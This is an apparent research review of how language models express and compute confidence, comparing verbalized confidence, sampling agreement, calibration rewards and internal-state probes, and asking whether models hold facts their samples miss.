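In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced what a model's stated confidence depends on. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, a model from their employer, Google DeepMind, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence category without any reasoning. The model might compute its confidence from the question and answer only when it reaches the request. Or it might compute its confidence as it processes the answer, store the result and retrieve it later.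 The model's internal state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so its state at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

Several interventions support the second account. Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" vector to the internal state at the line break raised or lowered the model's stated confidence. Doing the same at the next token had no effect. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other questions, the stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original state only at the line break partly reversed the drop.

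The researchers also copied the state at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had a smaller effect, so the state at the line break carries information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

Finally, they blocked the network from attending to particular tokens just before it produced a number. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the replies, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passes through the instructions in between. The researchers therefore describe stored confidence as the main source of the number but not the only one. They found a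 similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in the reasoning model Magistral Small, where information about confidence was spread across the chain of thought.

The stored information is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in verbalized confidence, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. Yet verbalized confidence was no more accurate than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

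Some of the information may also get lost or distorted on the way to the output. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that identified circuits (groups of connected components in the network) that inflate verbalized confidence on wrong answers. It also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction in a model's internal states that tracks calibration is at right angles to the one that tracks verbalized confidence. A model's internal estimate can therefore change while the number it states stays the same. Cacioli concludes that overconfidence is a failure to express information the model has. This can't explain every confident error, because even probes trained on internal states miss some.

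### Does a model act on its confidence?

A model's stated confidence could predict its errors without being connected to its behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for a connection in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options. In a separate request, it saw its own answer and chose one of ten confidence categories. It then got the same questions again with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the rest correctly, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question.

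In all four models, verbalized confidence and the probability of the chosen option each predicted which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the other measure. The correlation between the two was only 0.3 to 0.4. Verbalized confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but a model's decision to decline seems to draw on something that verbalized confidence reflects and option probabilities miss.

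This evidence is correlational. To test causation, the researchers added a vector to Gemma's internal states, and the share of questions it declined ranged from 66.5% at one extreme to 7% at the other. But they built the vector from option probabilities rather than verbalized confidence, by contrasting cases where the best answer was far ahead of the option to decline with cases where it was only slightly ahead. We would expect such a vector to change how often the model declines, whether or not it represents confidence in the answer. The experiment shows that an internal signal related to confidence can control behaviour, but not that the stated number does.

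The researchers also told the models to answer only if they were more than a given percentage sure. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o decline more often, but it didn't follow them literally. When the probabilities it assigned to the answer options implied 80% confidence, it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma rarely declined until the researchers rewrote the instruction.

The two studies by Kumaran and colleagues seem to conflict on when confidence forms. In the multiple-choice study, Gemma's internal state just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in verbalized confidence. In the trivia study, the state at that point explained only about 20%, and changing it had no effect on the confidence Gemma reported. The results probably differ because the model needs an answer to assess, and a multiple-choice prompt supplies all the candidates in advance.

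### Verbalized confidence compared with agreement

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared asking a model how sure it is with sampling its answers repeatedly. They tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1), which write a long chain of thought before answering. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, other sciences and the humanities. The researchers drew ten samples per question, each with an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and repeatedly picked subsets of the ten to estimate the results for fewer samples.

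Agreement here is the vote share, and verbalized confidence is the average over the samples that gave the most common answer. The combined score is

$$\text{combined} = \lambda \cdot \text{agreement} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{verbalized confidence}$$

with *λ* = 0.5. If two samples both answer 25, with confidences of 90% and 70%, agreement is 1, average confidence is 0.8 and the combined score is 0.9. If they give different answers, agreement is 0.5 and one answer wins at random. A winner with 90% confidence then has a combined score of 0.7.

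| AUROC | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Agreement over eight samples did better than a single verbalized confidence, but took eight times the compute. With equal numbers of samples, verbalized confidence did better on average in every field. Combining the two signals over two samples did better than using either one alone over eight.

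Results varied more across individual tasks. With eight samples, agreement was ahead on law, physics, engineering and AIME, a set of competition problems. AIME had only 60 questions but makes up a third of the mathematics average. Without it, that average would be 0.737 for a single verbalized confidence, 0.742 for agreement over eight samples, and 0.816 for both signals over two samples. AIME therefore accounts for most of agreement's lead over a single verbalized confidence, but combining the signals helps even without it.

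Verbalized confidence helps partly by breaking ties. With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. Suppose the two samples agree on 90% of the questions where the chosen answer is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. Then 45% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer are in the correct order, 5% are in the wrong order and 50% are tied. Tied pairs count as half, so the AUROC is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If verbalized confidence orders 70% of the tied pairs correctly, the AUROC rises to 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80.

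The choice of *λ* mattered little as long as both signals had some weight. The two signals ranked questions more similarly as the number of samples grew, which helps explain why most of the gain came with the second sample.

### Why long reasoning may weaken agreement

Del and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought already does some of what sampling does. The model can try several solutions and discard most of them before it answers. Doubts that would have made short samples disagree may then appear only in the reasoning.

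Suppose, as a simplification, that a long chain gives the majority answer from 15 short attempts at a question with two possible answers. On one question, short attempts are right 90% of the time, and on another they are wrong 60% of the time, so their agreement differs by 30 percentage points. Long chains are right almost every time on the first question and wrong 79% of the time on the second, so the difference shrinks to 21 points. The greater agreement among long chains would fit the finding by Hägele and colleagues that a larger reasoning budget made most models' errors slightly more consistent.

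Del and colleagues tested the effect directly by running gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology. For the same number of tokens, agreement was a clearly weaker signal with high effort, while verbalized confidence remained a strong one. But high effort makes samples longer, so the same number of tokens allows fewer of them, and agreement needs several samples to work well. The comparison is fair for someone with a limited budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning itself.

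### Small models that are nearly always sure

In some small models, verbalized confidence is almost useless. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B for an answer and a percentage on 1,000 trivia questions. It stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, although only 57% of its answers were right. The stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities on the same questions, so those probabilities contained useful information that was missing from the percentages.

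*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found similar overconfidence in five instruct models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their average verbalized confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token-probability confidence.

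On four easier tests, verbalized confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse. Good calibration on an easy test proves little, because even a constant score can be calibrated.

Small models can also fail to give a number. With one wording of the prompt, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a sentiment test contained a confidence score the software could read. An average over prompts would hide this failure.

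### The largest comparisons

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on MMLU-Pro. A judge model scored the hedging in each response. These scores were better calibrated and ranked answers better than either the models' stated confidence numbers or their token probabilities. The study left out sampling methods because of the computation they require.

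Verbalized confidence estimates generally improved with model size, and models as small as Qwen3-0.6B were often close to guessing. Reasoning also reduced the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning matched or beat the much larger GPT-4.1 in the quality of its uncertainty estimates. This may be why Del and colleagues found verbalized confidence so useful in reasoning models, while Cacioli found it nearly useless in a small model that answered directly.

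Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods, including sampling, on four models. The strongest of the four were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The table gives the average AUROC over three sets of open-ended questions.

| Model | One stated number | One stated distribution | Semantic entropy, five samples | Stated distributions, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.826 |
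| Qwen3-30B | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.779 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.717 | 0.809 |

Asking for a distribution worked better than asking for a number in all four models. It also reduced overconfidence. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B got about a quarter of the questions right, and its calibration error fell from 0.64 with a stated number to 0.20 with a distribution. Having to divide 100% among several answers and "none of the above" may make it harder for a model to assign nearly all of it to one answer.

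For GPT-5-mini, a single stated distribution beat all 11 sampling methods in the study, and the best of those averaged 0.769. Wang and Zhang suggest that this model varies its wording more, which could make answers with the same meaning look different. If so, the result partly reflects a weakness in how the sampling methods compare answers. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the GPT-5-mini result is only weak evidence about them.

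The last column of the table averages the confidences stated in five samples. Disagreement between samples lowers this average, so the score reflects both stated confidence and agreement. Its mean AUROC over the four models was 0.825, about the same as SteerConf's (0.826), the best of the more elaborate combinations.

SteerConf repeats the question with instructions that urge more or less caution, then combines the average confidence with how stable the answers and confidences are. It can backfire, as it did on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, where GPT-5-mini was right 96% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.44. Wang and Zhang attribute the error to an instruction to be as cautious as possible, which made the model far too unsure.

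DiNCo (average AUROC 0.817) also combines stated confidence with agreement between samples, but first checks whether the model accepts competing answers. If a model states 90% confidence in 1962 and 60% in 1964, the two answers can't both be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.5 and gets 0.6. It then averages this result with the agreement between samples.

### Why the rankings differ

Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, and got a different order again.

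| Study | Questions | Measure | Signals, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del and colleagues | Mostly multiple-choice | AUROC | Both combined, stated number, agreement |
| Tao and colleagues | Multiple-choice | AUROC and calibration | Hedging, ahead of stated numbers and token probabilities |
| Wang and Zhang | Open-ended | AUROC | Stated distributions over five samples, semantic entropy, stated number, hedging |
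| Terranova and colleagues | Multiple-choice | Calibration | Token probabilities, agreement, hedging, stated number |

One reason is that the studies measure different things. Terranova and colleagues ranked the signals by calibration, which penalizes stated confidence for being too high even if it ranks answers well. Del and colleagues chose AUROC to avoid that penalty.

"Token probability" also has two meanings. Terranova and colleagues used the probabilities of the letters A to D at the answer position, so wording doesn't affect the score. Tao and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the whole response, including a short chain of thought, so their score also reflects how predictable the wording is. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and averaged over the answer's tokens, token probabilities lost their advantage, with a calibration error of 0.537 compared with 0.490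 for hedging.

How well hedging indicates uncertainty depends on how it is scored. Wang and Zhang gave each phrase a fixed value, and hedging did worst of their four verbal methods. Tao and colleagues used a judge model to score hedging in the context of the whole response. The judge also gave high uncertainty to responses that ignored the instructions, and small models often got the questions wrong in those cases. Part of the AUROC for small models therefore reflects how well they follow instructions.

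Prompts and sampling settings also matter. Del and colleagues tried six ways of getting a confidence score, some of which had the model review its finished reasoning, and the AUROC in mathematics ranged from 0.676 to 0.738. They sampled two of their three models at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95, whereas Wang and Zhang used a temperature of 1 for all their models.

The studies also disagree about post-training. Terranova and colleagues found that it worsened the calibration of token probabilities and agreement among samples, but improved the calibration of stated numbers and hedges. Tao and colleagues found that it improved all three of their measures, including token probabilities, in the Qwen3 models they compared. Both studies found that post-training helps models state their confidence. They may differ on token probabilities because they computed them differently.

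### Training a model to state its confidence better

A developer who wants to improve verbalized confidence has to choose whether it should match the model's answer distribution or the model's chance of being right. Suppose a model always answers 1962 to a question whose right answer is 1964. Its stated confidence in 1962 should be 100% under the first goal and lower under the second. The two goals coincide only where the answer distribution is calibrated.

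In *SelfReflect* (2025), Michael Kirchhof and colleagues asked models to summarize all the answers they considered possible and how likely each was, then measured how far the summary was from the distribution of the model's actual samples. Models did poorly at this, even with chain-of-thought reasoning or fine-tuning. The models could write faithful summaries when the researchers sampled several answers and put them in the prompt. This makes the answer distribution easier to read but still requires the extra sampling.

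Cacioli tried to train a model to state in one reply the confidence that would otherwise take repeated sampling to estimate. The training data came from ten samples on each of 2,000 trivia questions. The target confidence was 5% if none of the ten was right and 95% if all ten were. The paper calls this self-consistency, but the targets are meant to reflect the model's chance of being right, as judged by an answer key, not how often its samples agree. A question with ten identical wrong answers therefore gets a target of 5%.

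Cacioli's preregistered plan failed. It kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false statements. Nearly all the remaining confidence targets were 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same targets in random order reached only 0.501, so the improvement did not come from learning the format. But the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and 77% of those it gave 95%. Its overall accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, perhaps because it had now trained on wrong answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge that was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The result needs replication because Cacioli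 chose this version after seeing the first one fail and tested it on one small model.

Calibration rewards train the stated number on whether each answer is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

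$$E[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The average score is highest when the stated confidence *c* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right. With *p* = 0.6, stating 60% gives an average score of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The best average score is *p*<sup>2</sup>, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the score included only the penalty for the gap between confidence and correctness, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

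Damani and colleagues reported that their reward made models much better calibrated than the ordinary reward did, with no loss of accuracy, including on question sets outside the training data. But their reward can only teach a model to use differences between questions that the model can detect. If a model is right on 98% of a set of questions and can't tell which ones it gets wrong, it earns the most reward by stating 98% confidence on all of them.

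## Knowledge that repeated sampling does not bring out

Sampling and stated confidence both assess answers that a model has given. If the right answer never comes up, neither shows whether the model lacks the fact or has it and fails to produce it. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by showing the model the right answer, by giving it a hint, or by reading its internal states. All three approaches suggest that models hold facts their samples miss, but readings of internal states are easy to misinterpret.

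### Knowledge as correct ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks candidate answers. For a question *q*, they pair every correct answer *a* with every incorrect answer *ã* and compute the share of pairs in which the correct one scores higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\{S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\}$$

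Here Ω is the set of pairs and *S* is the scoring method. The result is like an AUROC computed within one question, except that ties count as failures. The full definition also averages over all wordings of the question.

External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the whole answer or P(True). Internal methods can also use the model's internal states, usually through a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

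One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores for six candidate answers, using Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
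| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability orders only three of them correctly, because it ranks "Volvo" below "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" below every other answer. P(True) does better, but it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones.

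Anyone who sampled this model would conclude that it believes BMW makes the bus. "Volvo Buses" didn't appear once in 1,000 samples. But the probe's scores are low in absolute terms, and a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude both correct answers. The definition doesn't account for this because it uses only the order of the scores.

### A thousand samples per question

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1, and a language model graded the answers. If the dataset's answer wasn't among them, they added it. They trained a linear probe on separate questions, using pairs made up of a correct greedy answer and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature.

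The probe ranked answers better than every external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, for example an internal score of 0.7 against an external score of 0.5. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, so these models could often verify answers they rarely produced.

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the answer a probability below 1%. Drawing more samples would rarely help with these questions, because most of the missing answers probably have a probability below 0.3%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has only about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples.

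The researchers also used each method to choose one final answer. The table gives the average accuracy for the three models.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Probe's favourite among the samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's favourite, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

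A right answer was among the samples for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picked one for only 23.7%. The researchers suggest that many of the right answers it missed were lucky guesses. Whether a single right answer appears among 1,000 samples is therefore weak evidence of whether a model knows a fact.

The 9% figure has some weaknesses. The study used one wording per question, and a single grading error can create or destroy a perfect ranking. The added answer also comes from a database rather than the model, so its form might help the probe recognise it.

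### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

Probes require access to a model's internal states, which most companies don't provide. The test by Calderon and colleagues needs only the text the model produces. Under this test, a fact is encoded if the model can supply it after the original Wikipedia passage. An encoded fact is also recalled if the model answers each of four ordinary questions about it correctly most of the time.

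The benchmark has 2,150 facts, and the researchers drew eight samples per question from 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures became more common.

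Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and recalled 63% of those it had encoded. For the most-viewed pages, the figures were 99.5% and 85%. Recall was also lower when a question reversed the order of the source text. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts on reversed questions and 83% on questions that kept the original order. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce.

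Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because one success shows encoding but recall requires four. A model that passed each question 93% of the time, independently, would pass all four only 75% of the time. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 failed 26% of the time on the reversed questions alone. The passage may also contain clues to the answer, although the researchers removed facts that seemed easy to guess. A fact can also count as not recalled even when the model sampled the right answer, because a question with three correct samples out of eight still counts as a failure.

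Reasoning before answering helped two models built for reasoning recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled. With reasoning, they failed to recall only 11–12% of all the facts. Reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that a model hadn't encoded.

The models' answers became more consistently correct with reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps only by making the samples more varied, so that one is right by luck. Because of this, and because the facts need no derivation, Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. They cite concurrent work by Gekhman and others, who attribute the effect to the extra computation and to related facts that the model writes down first. When a model's direct samples are all wrong, letting it reason is a better test of whether it has the fact than drawing more direct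 samples.

### Supplying the first token

Models seem to miss many right answers by choosing the wrong first token. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the most probable tokens when a model answered wrongly or replied "unsure". For Llama 3 8B, the top token matched the right answer on 17% of the questions in one dataset, while at least one of the top five did on 58%. The second figure is probably too high, because three shared characters in a row counted as a match. Blocking "unsure" as a reply gave a firmer result. It raised Llama 3 70B's share of right answers from 11% to 23% on questions about well-known subjects, though the gain was smaller for the other models.

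*On the Tip of the Tongue*, from October 2026, tests the effect of the first token by starting the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and letting greedy decoding continue. It excludes one-token answers, since the hint would be the whole answer. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three English question sets. Starting the reply with random tokens lowered accuracy, so starting the reply for the model doesn't help in itself.

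The hint can bring out answers that sampling can't. For 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, top-p sampling at 0.95 could never have started the reference answer, because none of the first tokens it allows could begin that answer. The hint still corrected 40% of these errors, while completing every allowed first token gave a right answer for only 25% of them.

A first token also gives information away. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. To control for this, the researchers paired questions that had the same type of answer, and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They compared cases in which the model had originally given the two tokens about equal probability. If a token helped only by narrowing the possible answers, the model should be equally confident after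 either one. Four models were instead more confident after the right token in 60–67% of cases, against the 50% expected by chance, so they can distinguish right first tokens from wrong ones, but far from reliably.

Models rarely find the correct first character without the hint. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and score the resulting answers, it usually scored its own wrong start higher than the correct one. Reasoning worked better. Of the errors that the hint corrected in this model, 77% had at least one right answer among 16 samples with reasoning, compared with 59% of all its errors.

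### Information in the output probabilities

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) trains one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model will choose. Both probes work, and they often predict different options. This could mean that the model encodes the right answer but doesn't use it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked how much of such a gap can be detected without examining the model's internal activations.

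Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was given 1,200 sets of premises, each with a conclusion. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest had been made invalid by a single change. The model answered "YES" to all of them. A probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But even without the probe, the difference between the model's raw scores for "YES" and "NO" separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. The model always favored "YES", but usually less strongly when the conclusion was invalid.

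Moving the dividing line between the two answers from 0 to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. At that line, "YES" gets about 95% of the probability split between the two answers. So if 18 of 20 samples (90%) are "YES", the best reading for this model and prompt is still "NO". Including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as moving the line. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and the raw scores had 0.980, so very little was hidden.

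This explanation doesn't apply to *Inside-Out*. A constant lean toward "True" would raise every candidate's score without changing their ranking, so it can't explain why the probe ranked them better. The experiments by Villuri and colleagues also used small models and artificial tasks. But they show that researchers should compare a probe with the model's output probabilities, not just its answer, before calling knowledge hidden.

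### Estimating the spread from one pass

Probes can also predict disagreement. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a linear classifier on a model's internal states to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. For each training question, they draw ten samples at temperature 1 and compute the entropy, then split the questions at the value that best divides them into two groups. The probe takes the model's internal state at one token, either the last token of the question or one at the end of a single answer. Training requires no answer key, and the trained probe needs one pass through the model instead of ten samples.

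The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. They did only slightly worse when they used the model's hidden state from just before the first token of the answer. In one check, adding a source passage to trivia questions raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's estimate fell too, even though its training data contained no passages.

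Predicting the spread of a model's samples is a different task from predicting whether an answer is true. The spread depends only on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, so the model's internal states could in principle determine it completely, whereas truth also depends on the world. If a country moved its capital, an answer naming the old one would become false, but the semantic entropy of the model's samples would stay the same.

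When Kossen and colleagues used both kinds of probe to detect wrong answers, entropy probes and probes trained on correctness did about equally well on the question sets used for training. On a new question set, the entropy probes' AUROC averaged 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and answer length. The researchers suggest that correctness probes learn features specific to their training questions, such as which subjects the model does poorly on.

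Neither kind of probe performed as well as the methods that draw ten samples. Even a perfect entropy probe would have the same limits as semantic entropy. For example, it would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

### What a truth probe may learn instead

A probe trained on correctness can do well without detecting truth, for example when its labels are inaccurate. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and first labelled them by shared keywords. When strong language models judged the conclusions instead, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. The keyword labels had partly reflected how the conclusions were worded, so a probe could predict them from wording alone, even on new data.

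Surface features of the text can also indicate whether an answer is correct. With the better labels, a classifier that used ten such features, including length and format, had an AUROC of 0.947 for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Many wrong conclusions were fragments. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a probe chose among four answers to each of 39 questions. It picked a right answer 34 times, compared with the 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features picked a right answer 35 times, mostly by avoiding answers cut off or malformed.

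Plausibility is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which made it impossible to judge whether the conclusion followed, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. That score could partly reflect plausibility, since negated sentences, for example, tend to look less plausible. When the false conclusion only swapped the roles of two things, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the model did compute something about validity, but the overall score overstated it.

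The second task completely removed plausibility as a cue. An ant moves along a grid, and the model has to check a claim about the ant's final position. Every false position is the true end of some other path, so a probe given only the position has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With the path included, the probe's AUROC was 0.70 for paths of two or three steps and 0.58 for longer ones.

A probe may also learn how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's internal states to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. As a control, they made the same prediction from another model's states. On the full test sets, a model's own states had almost no advantage over the best alternative. Models are right and wrong on largely the same questions, so one model's states help predict whether another will answer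 correctly.

The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now had a consistent but small advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. In mathematics, they had none. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have some private information about whether they will recall a fact. By this test, though, most of what such a probe detects can also be detected from outside the model. *Inside-Out* avoids the problem because it compares answers to the same question, so the difficulty of the question is the same for each answer.

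Finally, a probe may fail on new material. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that their error probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric reason in *Correctness Is a Direction*. In two of three small models, the directions that separated right from wrong answers on science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to one another. The researchers have since given the paper a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its early claims of large gains in accuracy may not stand. Servedio et al. (2025) add that many earlier studies used artificial true and false statements, which limits what those studies show about text a model writes itself.

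### Truth or ease of recall

Even a probe that passes these controls may be detecting whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model makes this error because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and the same association produces the right answer when the sentence is about where he studied.

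To find such errors, the researchers prevented the network from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe, which used the internal state at the last token, and the AUROC of the answer's token probability.

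| Model and signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, probe | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, probe | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, token probability | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Training Llama to decline questions gave a similar result. It declined 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect recall. They also found that methods based on agreement between samples work poorly on associated errors, as we'd expect if a strong association produces the same wrong answer each time.

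Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because the researchers selected associated errors for depending on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But these errors also resembled correct answers in other ways, such as the effect of altering the model's internal representation of the subject. An AUROC of 0.69 is still better than guessing, so a weak signal of truth may remain. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about most.

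These results limit what the evidence from *Inside-Out* can show, but they don't contradict it. Cheang and colleagues tested whether a probe can distinguish wrong answers such as "Chicago" from correct answers to other questions. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a probe ranks a question's right answer above its wrong ones. A probe could fail to flag "Chicago" as wrong and still give "Honolulu" a higher score. Running the ranking test on associated errors would show how often that happens.

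## Working out what a model believes from several signals

Sample agreement, stated confidence and internal states can point to different answers to the same question. Before combining them, we need to know what would justify saying that a model believes something. Philosophers have proposed standards for this, and most require more than repeated answers to one prompt can provide.

### Whether models have degrees of belief

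Researchers often write that a model is, say, 70% confident. Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean this literally, as a claim that the model has a state that plays the same role as human confidence and helps cause its behaviour. Economists often use a weaker notion, in which a degree of belief only summarises a consistent pattern of choices. Keeling and Street think researchers can't mean this, because the researchers' evidence is usually answer frequencies or stated numbers rather than choices.

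It is plausible but unproven that language models have beliefs. Probes show that a model's internal states contain information about which sentences are true, but that information need not come from beliefs. If a model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could detect those instead.

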